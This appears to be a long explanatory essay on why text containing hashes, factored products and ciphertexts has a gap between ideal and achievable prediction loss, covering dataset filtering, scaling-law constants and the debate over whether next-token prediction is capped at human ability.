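Proving that P differs from NP would not establish the gap. It would mean that every efficient method fails on some instances of certain problems, but those instances might be extremely rare. A writer needs instances that are hard on average and must be able to produce each one together with its solution, as when someone chooses two primes and multiplies them. Impagliazzo called a hypothetical world where hard instances are common but nobody can generate them with their solutions Pessiland. P would differ from NP there, but efficiently generated text would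 have almost no gap.

A gap is easy to prove if the writer can use more computation than the predictor. Suppose each predictor may take time proportional to *n*² on the *n*th symbol, while the writer may take *n*³. The writer lists all such predictors and gives each infinitely many turns. On each turn, the writer simulates the chosen predictor on the text so far, then prints whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor assigns the lower probability. The chosen predictor loses at least 1 bit on each of its turns, except early in the text, when the writer may not have time to finish the simulation. The ideal loss is zero because the writer follows a fixed procedure.

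With hashes and factored products, the writer instead has the computational advantage. The writer computes a hash in a microsecond, while the predictor may spend years trying to invert it and still fail. This kind of gap, where the writer has a fixed polynomial amount of time and the predictor can use any polynomial amount, requires that one-way functions exist, which is still a conjecture.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller differences in computation may matter more for machine learning. They cite Ralph Merkle's 1978 work, in which an eavesdropper needs only quadratically more computation than the honest participants. A gap between quadratic or cubic time and higher polynomials might be relevant to attention in a transformer, and a gap between fixed and variable depth might be relevant to models that write out their steps. Such gaps could remain even if one-way functions didn't exist.

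### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that can learn any computable pattern. It gives every possible computer program a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. After reading part of a text, it discards every program whose output doesn't begin with that text. It then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output that symbol next.

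The total excess loss of Solomonoff's predictor on a text is at most about the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, no matter how long the text is. If 10,000 bits are enough to describe SHA-256 and the format of a list in which each random 128-bit key follows its hash, the predictor's excess loss on a million pairs is at most about 10,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per pair. An efficient predictor that treats both columns as random digits has an excess loss of about 256 bits per pair, half on the hash and half on the key.

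Solomonoff's predictor handles hashes by brute force. After reading a new hash, it keeps only the programs that contain a matching key, which amounts to trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. With unlimited computation, a program that inverts a function can be hardly longer than one that computes it, because it only adds an instruction to try every input until the output matches. Finzi and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when computation is limited.

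No algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, because a program may run for any length of time before printing its next symbol, or never print one. Limiting how long each program may run would make the predictions computable, but would still leave exponentially many programs to run. Any approximation that runs in polynomial time is an efficient predictor, so the lower bounds on loss apply to it too.

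### The cases compared

The table gives losses in bits. The achievable losses assume an ordinary computer and no better methods than the published ones. For the two general cases at the end, they assume only that the function is one-way or that the generator is secure.

| Text to predict | Ideal loss | Achievable loss | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime after a 2048-bit product | 0 | At most about 511, using Coppersmith's method | Polynomial-time factoring or a large quantum computer |
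| Random 128-bit key after its SHA-256 hash | 0 | About 68 with 2⁶⁰ tests | A fast preimage attack |
| Password from a list of a million, after its hash | 0 | 0, by hashing the list | No gap |
| SHA-256 hash after its plaintext | 0 | 0 for an ordinary program, perhaps 256 for a single pass of a network | Written steps or a tool that runs code |
| Answer to Rivest's time-lock puzzle | 0 | Over 2,000 without the long calculation | 80 trillion squarings, or factoring the product |
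| Megabyte of one-time-pad ciphertext | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 | No gap |
| Megabyte of English encrypted with a 256-bit key | 1,000,256 | About 8,000,000 | The key or a break of the cipher |
| Message printed after that ciphertext | 0 | About 1,000,000 | The key or a break of the cipher |
| Megabyte of keystream from a 256-bit seed | 256 | About 8,000,000 | The seed or a break of the generator |
| Linear congruential numbers, after the first few | 0 | 0 | No gap |
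| SIKE secret key after its public key | 0 | 0, but well over 100 with the methods known before July 2022 | Castryck and Decru's attack closed it |
| Input of a one-way permutation after its output | 0 | More than any multiple of log₂ *n* | An efficient inverter |
| *g*(*x*) followed by its *n*-bit seed *x* | *n* | At least about 2*n* | An efficient test that breaks *g* |

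## How much such text adds to the loss of real language models

A random key printed after its hash can add a hundred bits to an efficient predictor's loss. But few web pages contain such pairs, and developers remove many of them before training, so they probably add very little to a model's average loss.

### What filtering removes

Some of the most detailed filtering rules come from datasets of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a dataset built mainly from GitHub. One of the dataset's filters detects runs of 64 or more characters in Base64, a common way of storing binary data as text, and long sequences of hexadecimal or Unicode codes. It removes a file if a single match is longer than 1,024 characters or if matches make up more than half of the file. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still use the same two limits in *UltraData-Code*.

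A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, so it counts as a match, but one hash is too short to disqualify an ordinary file. In a list of such hashes, each followed by an eight-letter password, the hashes make up about 86% of the text, and the filter removes the whole file. A similar list of MD5 hashes, which have 32 characters, would pass this filter, but another rule would usually remove it, because the dataset keeps plain-text files only if they have names like "readme" or "notes". Lists of factored products fail a third rule, which requires at least a quarter of the characters to be letters. *StarCoder* (2023) introduced that rule to remove files full of numbers.

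Other datasets use similar rules. *OpenCoder* (2024) limits the share of hexadecimal characters and long strings, which it describes as a sign of "meaningless content such as base64 data, Hash encoding, url". *Dolma* (2024) excludes several data formats, including CSV and JSON, from its code, and *Common Corpus* (2025) drops files that are at least 75% digits. Google's C4, a web dataset, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which excludes most lines of hashes.

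Developers also look for individual secrets, such as API keys, which give programs access to online services. Tu and colleagues rewrite secrets and Base64 strings inside the files they keep. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) compares two versions of Dolma's code in seven programming languages. The later version took its code from a source with stricter filtering. It had 65% fewer snippets containing secret keys, although it had about 4% more snippets in total.

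### A rough estimate

Let *s* be the share of tokens in random-looking strings, and *b* the loss in bits on each of those tokens. The strings then add *s* × *b* bits to the average loss per token. Even a predictor with unlimited computation could not avoid most of this loss, because API keys are random and the commit identifiers on GitHub are hashes of files that usually aren't on the same page. If *d* is the fraction of these tokens that the earlier text determines but no efficient predictor can compute, the excess loss due to limited computation is only *s* × *d* × *b* bits per token.

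The available counts are of keys, not tokens. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a scan of more than a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2022 found 10 million secrets, about one per hundred commits. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports 34 secret keys in 400 hand-checked files.

The SantaCoder figure gives a rough value for *s*. Files in the first version of The Stack average about 4,800 characters, so 400 of them would contain about 1.9 million characters. If each key has 40 characters, the 34 keys make up 0.07% of the text. Random strings also break into shorter tokens than code does. Assuming two characters per token for keys and three for code, keys account for about 0.1% of tokens. This estimate may be too high for keys, because the files were used to test detection software and may contain more keys than usual, but it also leaves out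 hashes and encoded files.

Each hexadecimal digit adds 4 bits to the loss, so with two digits per token, *b* is 8 bits. The 1% used for *d* in the table is a guess. It may be too high, because a page counts only if it contains both a hash and its plaintext, and many of those plaintexts are common passwords that a short search would find.

| Assumed share of tokens in random-looking strings | Contribution to average loss (bits per token) | Part that is excess loss, if *d* = 1% |
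|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

With the middle row's figures, such text would account for about 800 million bits (100 megabytes) of excess loss in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The total loss on the whole training set would be nearly 30 trillion bits, at the 2.8 bits per token of a large model from 2022.

Encoded images don't fit this estimate well. A compressed image written in Base64 looks random to a language model, but compression uses no secret key. An efficient program could decode the beginning of the image and predict the rest somewhat better than chance, so some of the loss is avoidable.

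### The constant in scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training text grow, which leaves the constant *E*. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69 in natural-logarithm units, or 2.44 bits per token. For their own model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the other terms add 0.12 bits for limited size and 0.24 for limited text.

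The fit can't establish that *E* is the entropy of text, though researchers often describe it that way. Suppose two training sets are identical except that 1% of the tokens are random hexadecimal digits in the first and the output of a pseudorandom generator with a single 256-bit seed in the second. The ideal loss is almost 0.08 bits per token lower for the second set, because the seed determines all those digits. But training a series of models and fitting a curve to their losses is an efficient procedure. If it gave noticeably different constants for the two sets, it would distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which no efficient test can do. Both fits must therefore include the same 0.08 bits in *E*.

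The constant *E* doesn't measure the lowest achievable loss either, because it describes only one family of networks trained in one way. A hash printed after its plaintext would add to *E* if none of those networks learned to compute it, even though a laptop can compute the hash and so predict it with no loss. A larger network might suddenly learn the calculation, and a smooth curve fitted to smaller networks would not predict this.

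The value of *E* is also uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the losses of Hoffmann's models from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got *E* = 1.82, or 2.62 bits. This differs from Hoffmann's value by 0.18 bits per token, which is more than 20 times the contribution of all random-looking strings in the table's middle row and over 2,000 times the part of that contribution that is excess loss. Even if *E* measured what its usual description suggests, such strings would be far too rare to affect it noticeably. Values from different studies are hard to compare because *E* depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

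### Recalling published pairs

The MD5 hash of the word "password" begins with 5f4dcc3b and appears on many web pages. A model that has memorised the pair can output "password" when given the hash, without inverting MD5. It can also predict most of the hash. If this hash appears on 1% of the lines in lists of cracked passwords, the model can give it a probability of 1% before the line begins. Its loss is then about 6.6 bits on the whole hash, instead of 128, and close to zero on the word.

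Such a pair is worth memorising only if it repeats, because storing a string that appears once takes as much information as it saves. Storing the hash takes about 128 bits, and each further appearance saves over 120 bits of loss. Removing duplicate files reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it. Tu and colleagues, for example, keep about half of the files in each group of near-duplicates. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may memorise even a random key if it recurs across repositories or appears beside distinctive text.

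Language models probably do not memorise most such strings well enough to reproduce them. Rabin and colleagues took code from the training data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, hid the email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys in it, and prompted the model to fill them in. The model reproduced the right string for at most 0.63% of prompts on the first attempt. With ten attempts per prompt, the newer of two versions succeeded on 2.41%. These rates combine all three kinds of string, so they are weak evidence about keys alone, and larger models may memorise more.

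A tester can separate recall from computation by comparing a model's loss on published pairs with its loss on new ones of the same kind. The factors of RSA-100 have been public since 1991. If a model predicts them with almost no loss but loses nearly 160 bits on a factor of a new 100-digit product, it is recalling the published factors. A model that could factor would do about equally well on both. It should also do worse on longer products, whereas recall depends mainly on how often a pair appears in the training text.

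For hashes, the tester can choose random 128-bit keys after training has ended, show the model each hash followed by its key, and measure the loss on the key. This is more sensitive than checking whether the model gets the whole key right, since a way to partly invert the hash would lower the loss without bringing it to zero. Luck is unlikely to explain a large drop, because a predictor that learns nothing from the hash would get a loss 20 bits below the expected 128 at most about once in a million trials.

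The same method works when the plaintext comes first, but the tester must then decide whether the model may write out steps or run code. If the model may run code, success shows only that it can use the tool.

### Training on tokens that can't be learned

Random text could still harm a model by using up training that would otherwise improve its other predictions. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random tokens to ordinary web text and training models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the mixture. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. Average accuracy on four classification tests was 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20%.

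These percentages exclude the loss on the noise itself, which fell very slowly during training. A token drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 has a loss of 15.6 bits, so 5% noise adds almost 0.8 bits to the average loss on the mixture. Ru and colleagues explain the small effect on clean text by assuming that noise and clean text never share a beginning, so a model can learn separate predictions for each. This assumption fits whole pages of gibberish better than a hash in the middle of a readable file.

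Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, studied noise inside readable text by replacing about 10% of tokens. A model normally has to predict each wrong token and also use it as context for predicting what follows, and they separated these two effects. Random replacements did more harm as tokens to predict. A model trained to predict them did worse on 99.6% of 19,531 test passages than one that only had them as context. Plausible but wrong words did more harm as context.

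This suggests that leaving hashes and keys out of the loss calculation, while keeping them in the text, would remove much of the harm they do. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used single tokens scattered through the text instead of long random strings. Leaving out the loss on plausible wrong words did not help, even when the researchers knew exactly where those words were. Marking them in the input as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage.

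A model also gains little from training on such strings. Finzi and colleagues describe configuration files full of random API keys and hashes as having "negligible learnable content". They estimate the learnable structure in a text from the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. On a file of hashes, the loss soon settles at 4 bits per digit, so the area is small. Their claim about configuration files is an illustration, not a measurement, but it agrees with their theorem on pseudorandom text. It doesn't apply to famous pairs, which a model can usefully memorise.

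In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) developed a way to skip unhelpful tokens automatically. They first train a reference model on high-quality text. The main model then reads every token but learns only from those on which its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most, typically 60 or 70% of the total. Both models have a loss of about 4 bits per digit on a hash, so the difference is close to zero and the method tends to skip the hash. If the method used the ideal loss in place of the reference model's, it would select a key that follows its hash, because the excess loss there is as large as it can be.

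This method raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1%. Little of that gain can come from skipping noise, because the reference model had been trained on carefully chosen mathematical text, which steered the main model towards the subject of the tests. When Lin and colleagues used a reference model trained without such text, the gain was at most 3.3 percentage points.

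They also tracked the loss on individual tokens during ordinary training on mathematical web pages. For 11% of tokens it stayed high throughout, which they say is probably due to randomness in the text. The loss curves can't confirm this, since text that is determined but infeasible to compute would produce the same curves. The 11% includes any token whose loss remained above average, such as an unexpected word, so it isn't an estimate of the share of hashes and keys.

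Methods that favour difficult tokens can instead give such text more weight. *ESLM* (2025) selects the tokens with the highest loss or the most uncertain predictions, to avoid wasting computation on easy ones. Hashes and keys score highly on both measures. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) warns that weighting tokens by uncertainty alone can give more weight to noise during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

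Lin and colleagues tested their method only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful text without the method.

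## Whether the cases concern intelligence or only computational complexity

People disagree about what these examples imply for language models, though nobody in the dispute expects a model to recover a random key from its hash. Yudkowsky offered them in reply to the belief that a model trained on human writing can never become more capable than the writers. One commenter on his post had heard this belief from skilled Google engineers, who changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

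The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some text on the web prints *f*(*X*) before *X*, where *f* is easy to compute but hard to invert.
2. When *X* is neither guessable nor already published, a predictor can reach a low loss on it only by working it out from *f*(*X*).
3. No human can do this, so a predictor with exactly human abilities has a large excess loss on such text.
4. Training rewards any reduction in log loss, whatever the abilities of the person who wrote the text.
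5. Therefore, the training objective has no ceiling at human level.

People sometimes draw two stronger conclusions from the same examples. One is that training will push models past human level, which also assumes that training finds the improvements the objective rewards. The other is that a lower loss means more intelligence, which assumes that only intelligence lowers the loss. Hashes support neither assumption. *Quick Thoughts on Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that Yudkowsky's example of predicting nonsense words shows only that the limit of performance is far superhuman.

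### A demand beyond any possible computer

The commenter who called the demonstrations "folk theorems", probably Yudkowsky himself, made the very strong claim that a predictor could keep reducing its loss past anything computable with "all the negentropy in the reachable universe". Negentropy here means energy that can still do useful work.

Physics allows a rough estimate of how far trial and error could go. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is smaller at lower temperatures. At the present temperature of deep space, the Sun's entire lifetime output could power about 2²²¹ erasures. Turning all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would be enough for about 2³⁰⁸, and waiting for space to become far colder might raise this to around 2⁴⁰⁰. If each test of a key erases at least one bit, trial and error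 could never cover the possibilities for a random 512-bit key. Computers that avoid erasing bits could escape this limit but would still need an immense amount of time.

One such case is enough to refute the claim that predicting human text never requires more than human ability. But a task that no possible computer can do cannot distinguish a superhuman predictor from a human one, because both would fail at it. If a training set contained only random keys and their hashes, its ideal loss would be far below anything a person could reach. Yet if SHA-256 has no weakness, a superintelligence could beat a person with a computer only by trying more keys. The example therefore shows that human ability does not limit how low the ideal loss can be. Showing that a feasible predictor can do better than people requires a different kind of text.

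### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano's objection starts from the gap between perfect and actual performance. He asks Yudkowsky's readers to imagine a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. The encryption has to include random data, as current versions of RSA do, so that the player can't test guesses.

The player must break the encryption to win every round. Christiano says this makes the game in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a player who ignores the ciphertext and picks moves at random wins a third of the time. It would be odd to say that player had made progress on a task harder than proving the theorem.

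The cipher's security also rules out partial skill at reading the move. If the opponent plays at random, an efficient player who won noticeably more than a third of rounds would have found a way to break the cipher.

A player can still improve if the opponent has habits. Against someone who plays rock half the time, always playing paper wins half the rounds, and the ciphertext doesn't help. Web text also mixes learnable patterns with strings that nobody can decode, and a model's average loss can fall substantially without the model getting any better at predicting those strings.

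Christiano accepts that perfect prediction is much harder than being a human and that training on this objective could produce wildly superhuman systems. But he denies that one can infer much from that difficulty about a model whose predictions are nowhere near perfect. He thinks reaching GPT-4's loss on its own task is probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

### Kulveit's objection

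Jan Kulveit also agrees that learning to predict web text need not stop at human level, but he rejects a further claim in Yudkowsky's post, that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human.

Kulveit argues that brains predict their own sensory input, among other things, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the web perfectly. He mentions a friend whose work on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson required a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. People and GPTs differ in what they try to predict, how they are built and how much they can compute. Both have to use limited computation where it reduces their errors most, so one can learn little about either from a part of the task that is impossible. Kulveit compares this to people trying to predict winning lottery numbers, where one can't infer much about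 their minds from how hard it is to succeed.

Rough estimates support his view that a model would not use computation on hashes. Hoffmann's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does about 140 billion operations for each token. An ordinary processor needs about 3 billion, or 2% as many, to test a million keys against a SHA-256 hash. A network that could do this with as few operations would save 20 bits on the last five digits of each random key that follows its hash. Hoffmann's scaling law implies that making the whole network 2% larger would instead save about 0.0008 bits on every token.

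The hashing circuit would therefore be the better choice only if such keys appeared at least once in every 25,000 tokens. *SantaCoder*'s count of secret keys in source code, combined with the earlier guess that 1% of them follow their own hash, implies about one in every two million tokens. A real network would also need far more computation than a processor to calculate a hash.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task" to answer people who thought imitating humans couldn't require abilities that humans lack. He said he hadn't compared GPT's task with every possible description of what a brain does.

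Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong but considered the comparison a "type error", because a task is hard or easy only relative to a required level of performance. Humans can't predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 can't do what humans do with their senses, so neither task is simply harder. Kulveit added that a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can remember, but that this implies very little about which is more capable overall.

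A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post accused him of making a bold claim and then defending a modest one. The reviewer agrees that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task, but rejects the claim that this task is harder than being human, because more intelligent people also do better at being human.

The modest claim is enough to refute the belief in a human ceiling. Yudkowsky also used the difficulty of the task to argue that GPTs probably don't think as humans do. The reviewer suggests that this argument depends much more on whether GPTs and humans face different tasks than on whose task is harder.

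### The slope at human level

Another commenter thought Kulveit had paid too much attention to the lowest possible loss. The commenter took Yudkowsky's argument to be about whether a predictor with roughly human abilities would still reduce its loss by becoming more capable.

This is a better argument, because training works through small improvements and isn't affected by a distant minimum, but hashes are among the worst examples for it. A network with every ordinary human skill that has just read the hash of a random 128-bit key can't reduce its loss on the key by learning more about people, science or language. It has to compute the hashes of candidate keys, and it gains nothing if it can complete only 56 of the 64 rounds.

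Even the complete calculation helps only near the end of the key, where each doubling of the number of tests saves one more bit. Prediction can therefore improve gradually, but the improvement comes from running more tests, and a person with a graphics card can already save 34 bits in a second.

Someone might still discover a weakness in SHA-256 that makes testing unnecessary. A network would be unlikely to learn such an attack gradually through training, because a network that has learned most of an attack usually predicts no better than one that has learned none of it.

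Ideas lower the loss more often with products of primes. Coppersmith's method, for example, halves the loss on the smaller factor of a 2048-bit product. But the loss falls only when the whole method works, so a network would get little training signal while learning its parts.

Predictions of a medical report can improve gradually, as the argument requires. AGI Friday bases its version of the argument on doctors writing about their patients. Suppose a report describes the symptoms and ends with a diagnosis that only a later test revealed. A poorly informed reader who considers eight diagnoses equally likely has a loss of 3 bits on the diagnosis. A good doctor might reduce the possibilities to four, for a loss of 2 bits, and a predictor that noticed a pattern no doctor knows could reduce them to two, for a loss of 1 bit. Each improvement lowers the loss immediately, including improvements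 beyond the level of the best doctor.

### Superhuman predictions that are feasible

A commenter on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* made a related complaint about presentation. The commenter argued that hashes clearly show the objective is vastly superhuman, but that such an extreme example might suggest no superhuman ability is realistic any time soon. The commenter proposed more attainable abilities, such as recognising more kinds of people than any individual has met, noticing statistical patterns nobody has thought about, and writing in one attempt what people produce through long revision.

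People have learned to work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keyboard. Text may contain many similar clues that nobody has noticed. Unlike the clue in a hash, these can be faint but still usable, and a model that gets slightly better at using one makes slightly better predictions.

Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post applied the idea to chess. titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained only on games between humans. It would have to understand chess brilliantly to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but it would still be learning human chess, and the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that many texts give the outcome first. If each game's record began by naming the winner, one could write "This is a game which white wins" and let a good enough predictor supply White's moves. He expected the resulting play to be superhuman.

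Bayes' rule shows how an ideal predictor would use that line. It gives each move *m* the probability

*P*(*m* given a White win) = *P*(*m*) × *P*(White wins after *m*) / *P*(White wins),

where every probability also depends on the position. Suppose players choose a natural move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a brilliant move 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Announcing a White win raises the probability of the brilliant move from 10% to about 17%. The predictor would therefore still usually play the natural move, so Shlomi's method may need more than a sentence about the winner.

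But to make this prediction, the predictor has to estimate how often each move leads to a win. Someone with those estimates could choose the brilliant move. In this example, good prediction requires knowledge that the players lacked, even though text generated from the predictor mostly repeats their mistakes. The commenters were discussing a hypothetical system, so their example doesn't show that training would produce such a predictor.

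### Lower loss without more intelligence

A model can lower its loss by memorising that 5f4dcc3b begins the MD5 hash of "password", though few people would call that an increase in intelligence. A model that runs on a faster computer and tests more keys also lowers its loss without learning anything.

Loss also counts every token equally, whereas people care much more about some than others. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of the sentence opening "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People want to know whether a model can name the country, but the objective rewards it just as much for predicting "capital" after "the". Two models with the same average loss might therefore differ greatly in the abilities people value. Ward A concludes from this that human-centred tests vastly underestimate how general GPTs are.

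Christiano raises a further difficulty with inferring intelligence from the loss. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict the words of a person who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful reasoning steps that people wrote down. He expects this copying to matter little as prediction approaches perfection, but thinks AI could transform the world well before then. We would therefore need experiments to learn how such a model thinks, because we can't infer it from the lowest possible loss.

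*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares language-model training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections afterwards. If the theory is right, human abilities such as algebra also grew out of a prediction task, although a person doing algebra isn't trying to guess the next sensation. The task a system was trained on doesn't show what kind of thinking it uses. This undermines both the claim that a language model "only" predicts words and the claim that it must be developing a superhuman ability to invert hashes.

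### Definitions of intelligence and the cost of computing

Whether inverting a hash shows intelligence depends on whether one's definition considers computation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as average success across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. An agent's score doesn't depend on how much computation it uses. A predictor that tried all 2¹²⁸ keys would therefore score higher than an otherwise identical one that couldn't, even though the extra code might be only a few lines.

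Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains the problem with ignoring computational resources. He considers a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible beginning of a conversation. Conversations of limited length have only finitely many beginnings, so such a table exists mathematically, and a machine that looked up its replies there would pass for human. Anyone who says that no machine could do this must therefore appeal to resources, such as the size of the table. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible conversations of just 1,000 letters, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

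Some philosophers go further and say that the table wouldn't be intelligent, while an efficient program giving exactly the same replies would be. Aaronson finds this view interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

The essay also discusses what it means to know a number. When Aaronson wrote it, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Somebody could have claimed a new record with "the first prime larger than that", which is also a definite number. Aaronson says this wouldn't count because people know a fast procedure for writing out the digits of the first number, but none that is provably as fast for the second.

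By the same standard, someone who reads a 2048-bit product doesn't know its prime factors, even though the product determines them. Many formal theories of knowledge assume that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, a problem Aaronson discusses under the name logical omniscience. The ideal predictor is logically omniscient. It treats a product as equivalent to its factors and a hash as equivalent to the plaintexts that fit it, so its loss is a poor measure of what we could expect a limited mind to know.

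Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built computational limits into their definition of bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent's program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the agent's environment. If no program on that machine can find a random key from its hash, a program can fail to find the key and still be bounded-optimal.

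If a definition of intelligence ignores how much computation is used, inversion counts as intelligence, but a trivial program on an impossibly large computer also counts as highly intelligent. Under a definition that takes computation into account, being unable to invert a secure hash isn't a lack of intelligence. Factoring is less clear, because nobody knows how well the best program for an ordinary computer would do. A bounded-optimal agent might have a much lower loss on prime factors than any published method.

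### Better algorithms and longer searches

A predictor can reduce its loss on hashes, ciphertexts and factorizations by finding a better algorithm or by searching longer with the algorithms it has. Only finding a better algorithm resembles what people usually mean by intelligence.

The idea behind the attack on HAWK-256 helped as much as running the old attack on computers 67 million times as fast. The idea behind Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE helped even more. By contrast, most of the work in Eric Lu's factorization of RSA-260 was running a known algorithm.

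An algorithm can also be reused. Once Castryck and Decru published theirs, anyone could use it on any SIKE key. Somebody who finds one 128-bit key by testing candidates has to start again for the next one. A predictor reading a list of a million pairs would need to discover an algorithm only once, but it would have to repeat a search for every line.

If SHA-256 is as secure as people believe, there is nothing important left to discover about it and the only remaining work is search, so insight would not let one predictor do much better than another with the same computer. That makes a hash a good example of a large gap between ideal and achievable loss, but a poor test of intelligence. Factoring 8,051 is in some respects a better test. A reader who notices that it equals 90² − 7² can factor it in seconds, while one who doesn't may need 23 divisions.

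The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a computer can also search for algorithms. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time and checks every answer they produce. On factoring, it is slower than the fastest possible method by only a constant factor, so if a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, Levin's program also factors in polynomial time. But if the shortest version of that algorithm is 10,000 bits long, the constant is around 2^10,000, and the program would be far too slow to use.

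Mathematicians also search for a good method among a vast number of bad ones, but their skill lies in knowing which few to try. The models that found the weaknesses in HAWK and KINDI seem to have had some of this skill. They worked for hours, wrote programs and tested ideas, whereas a model predicting web text has to commit to the first digit of a key immediately after the hash. These models had probably learned much more from papers, code and later training than from any list of hashes, because such lists contribute so little to the loss. Their success is evidence that AI systems can become good at breaking codes, but not that they do so by learning to predict hash pairs.

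### The direction of the calculation

People who publish lists of hashes use a computer because hashing by hand takes too long, so a predictor of those hashes does not have to outthink a person. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of SHA-256 with pencil and paper in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that speed, all 64 rounds would take about 18 hours.

The author's intelligence has no effect on how hard the text is to predict. If a superintelligence and a ten-line script each hashed random keys, their text would be equally unpredictable. An author who lost a key would be no better than a stranger at recovering it from the hash, even with the computer that produced the hash in a microsecond.

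Yudkowsky is therefore right that a predictor as intelligent as the writer may still be unable to predict the text. But the difference in difficulty here comes from the direction of the calculation. The same person with the same laptop can compute a hash from its key but cannot feasibly recover the key from the hash. If the author prints the keys first, the laptop can predict every hash. A language model limited to a single pass might still fail, as Marcus argued, but few people would conclude that the laptop is more intelligent than the model.
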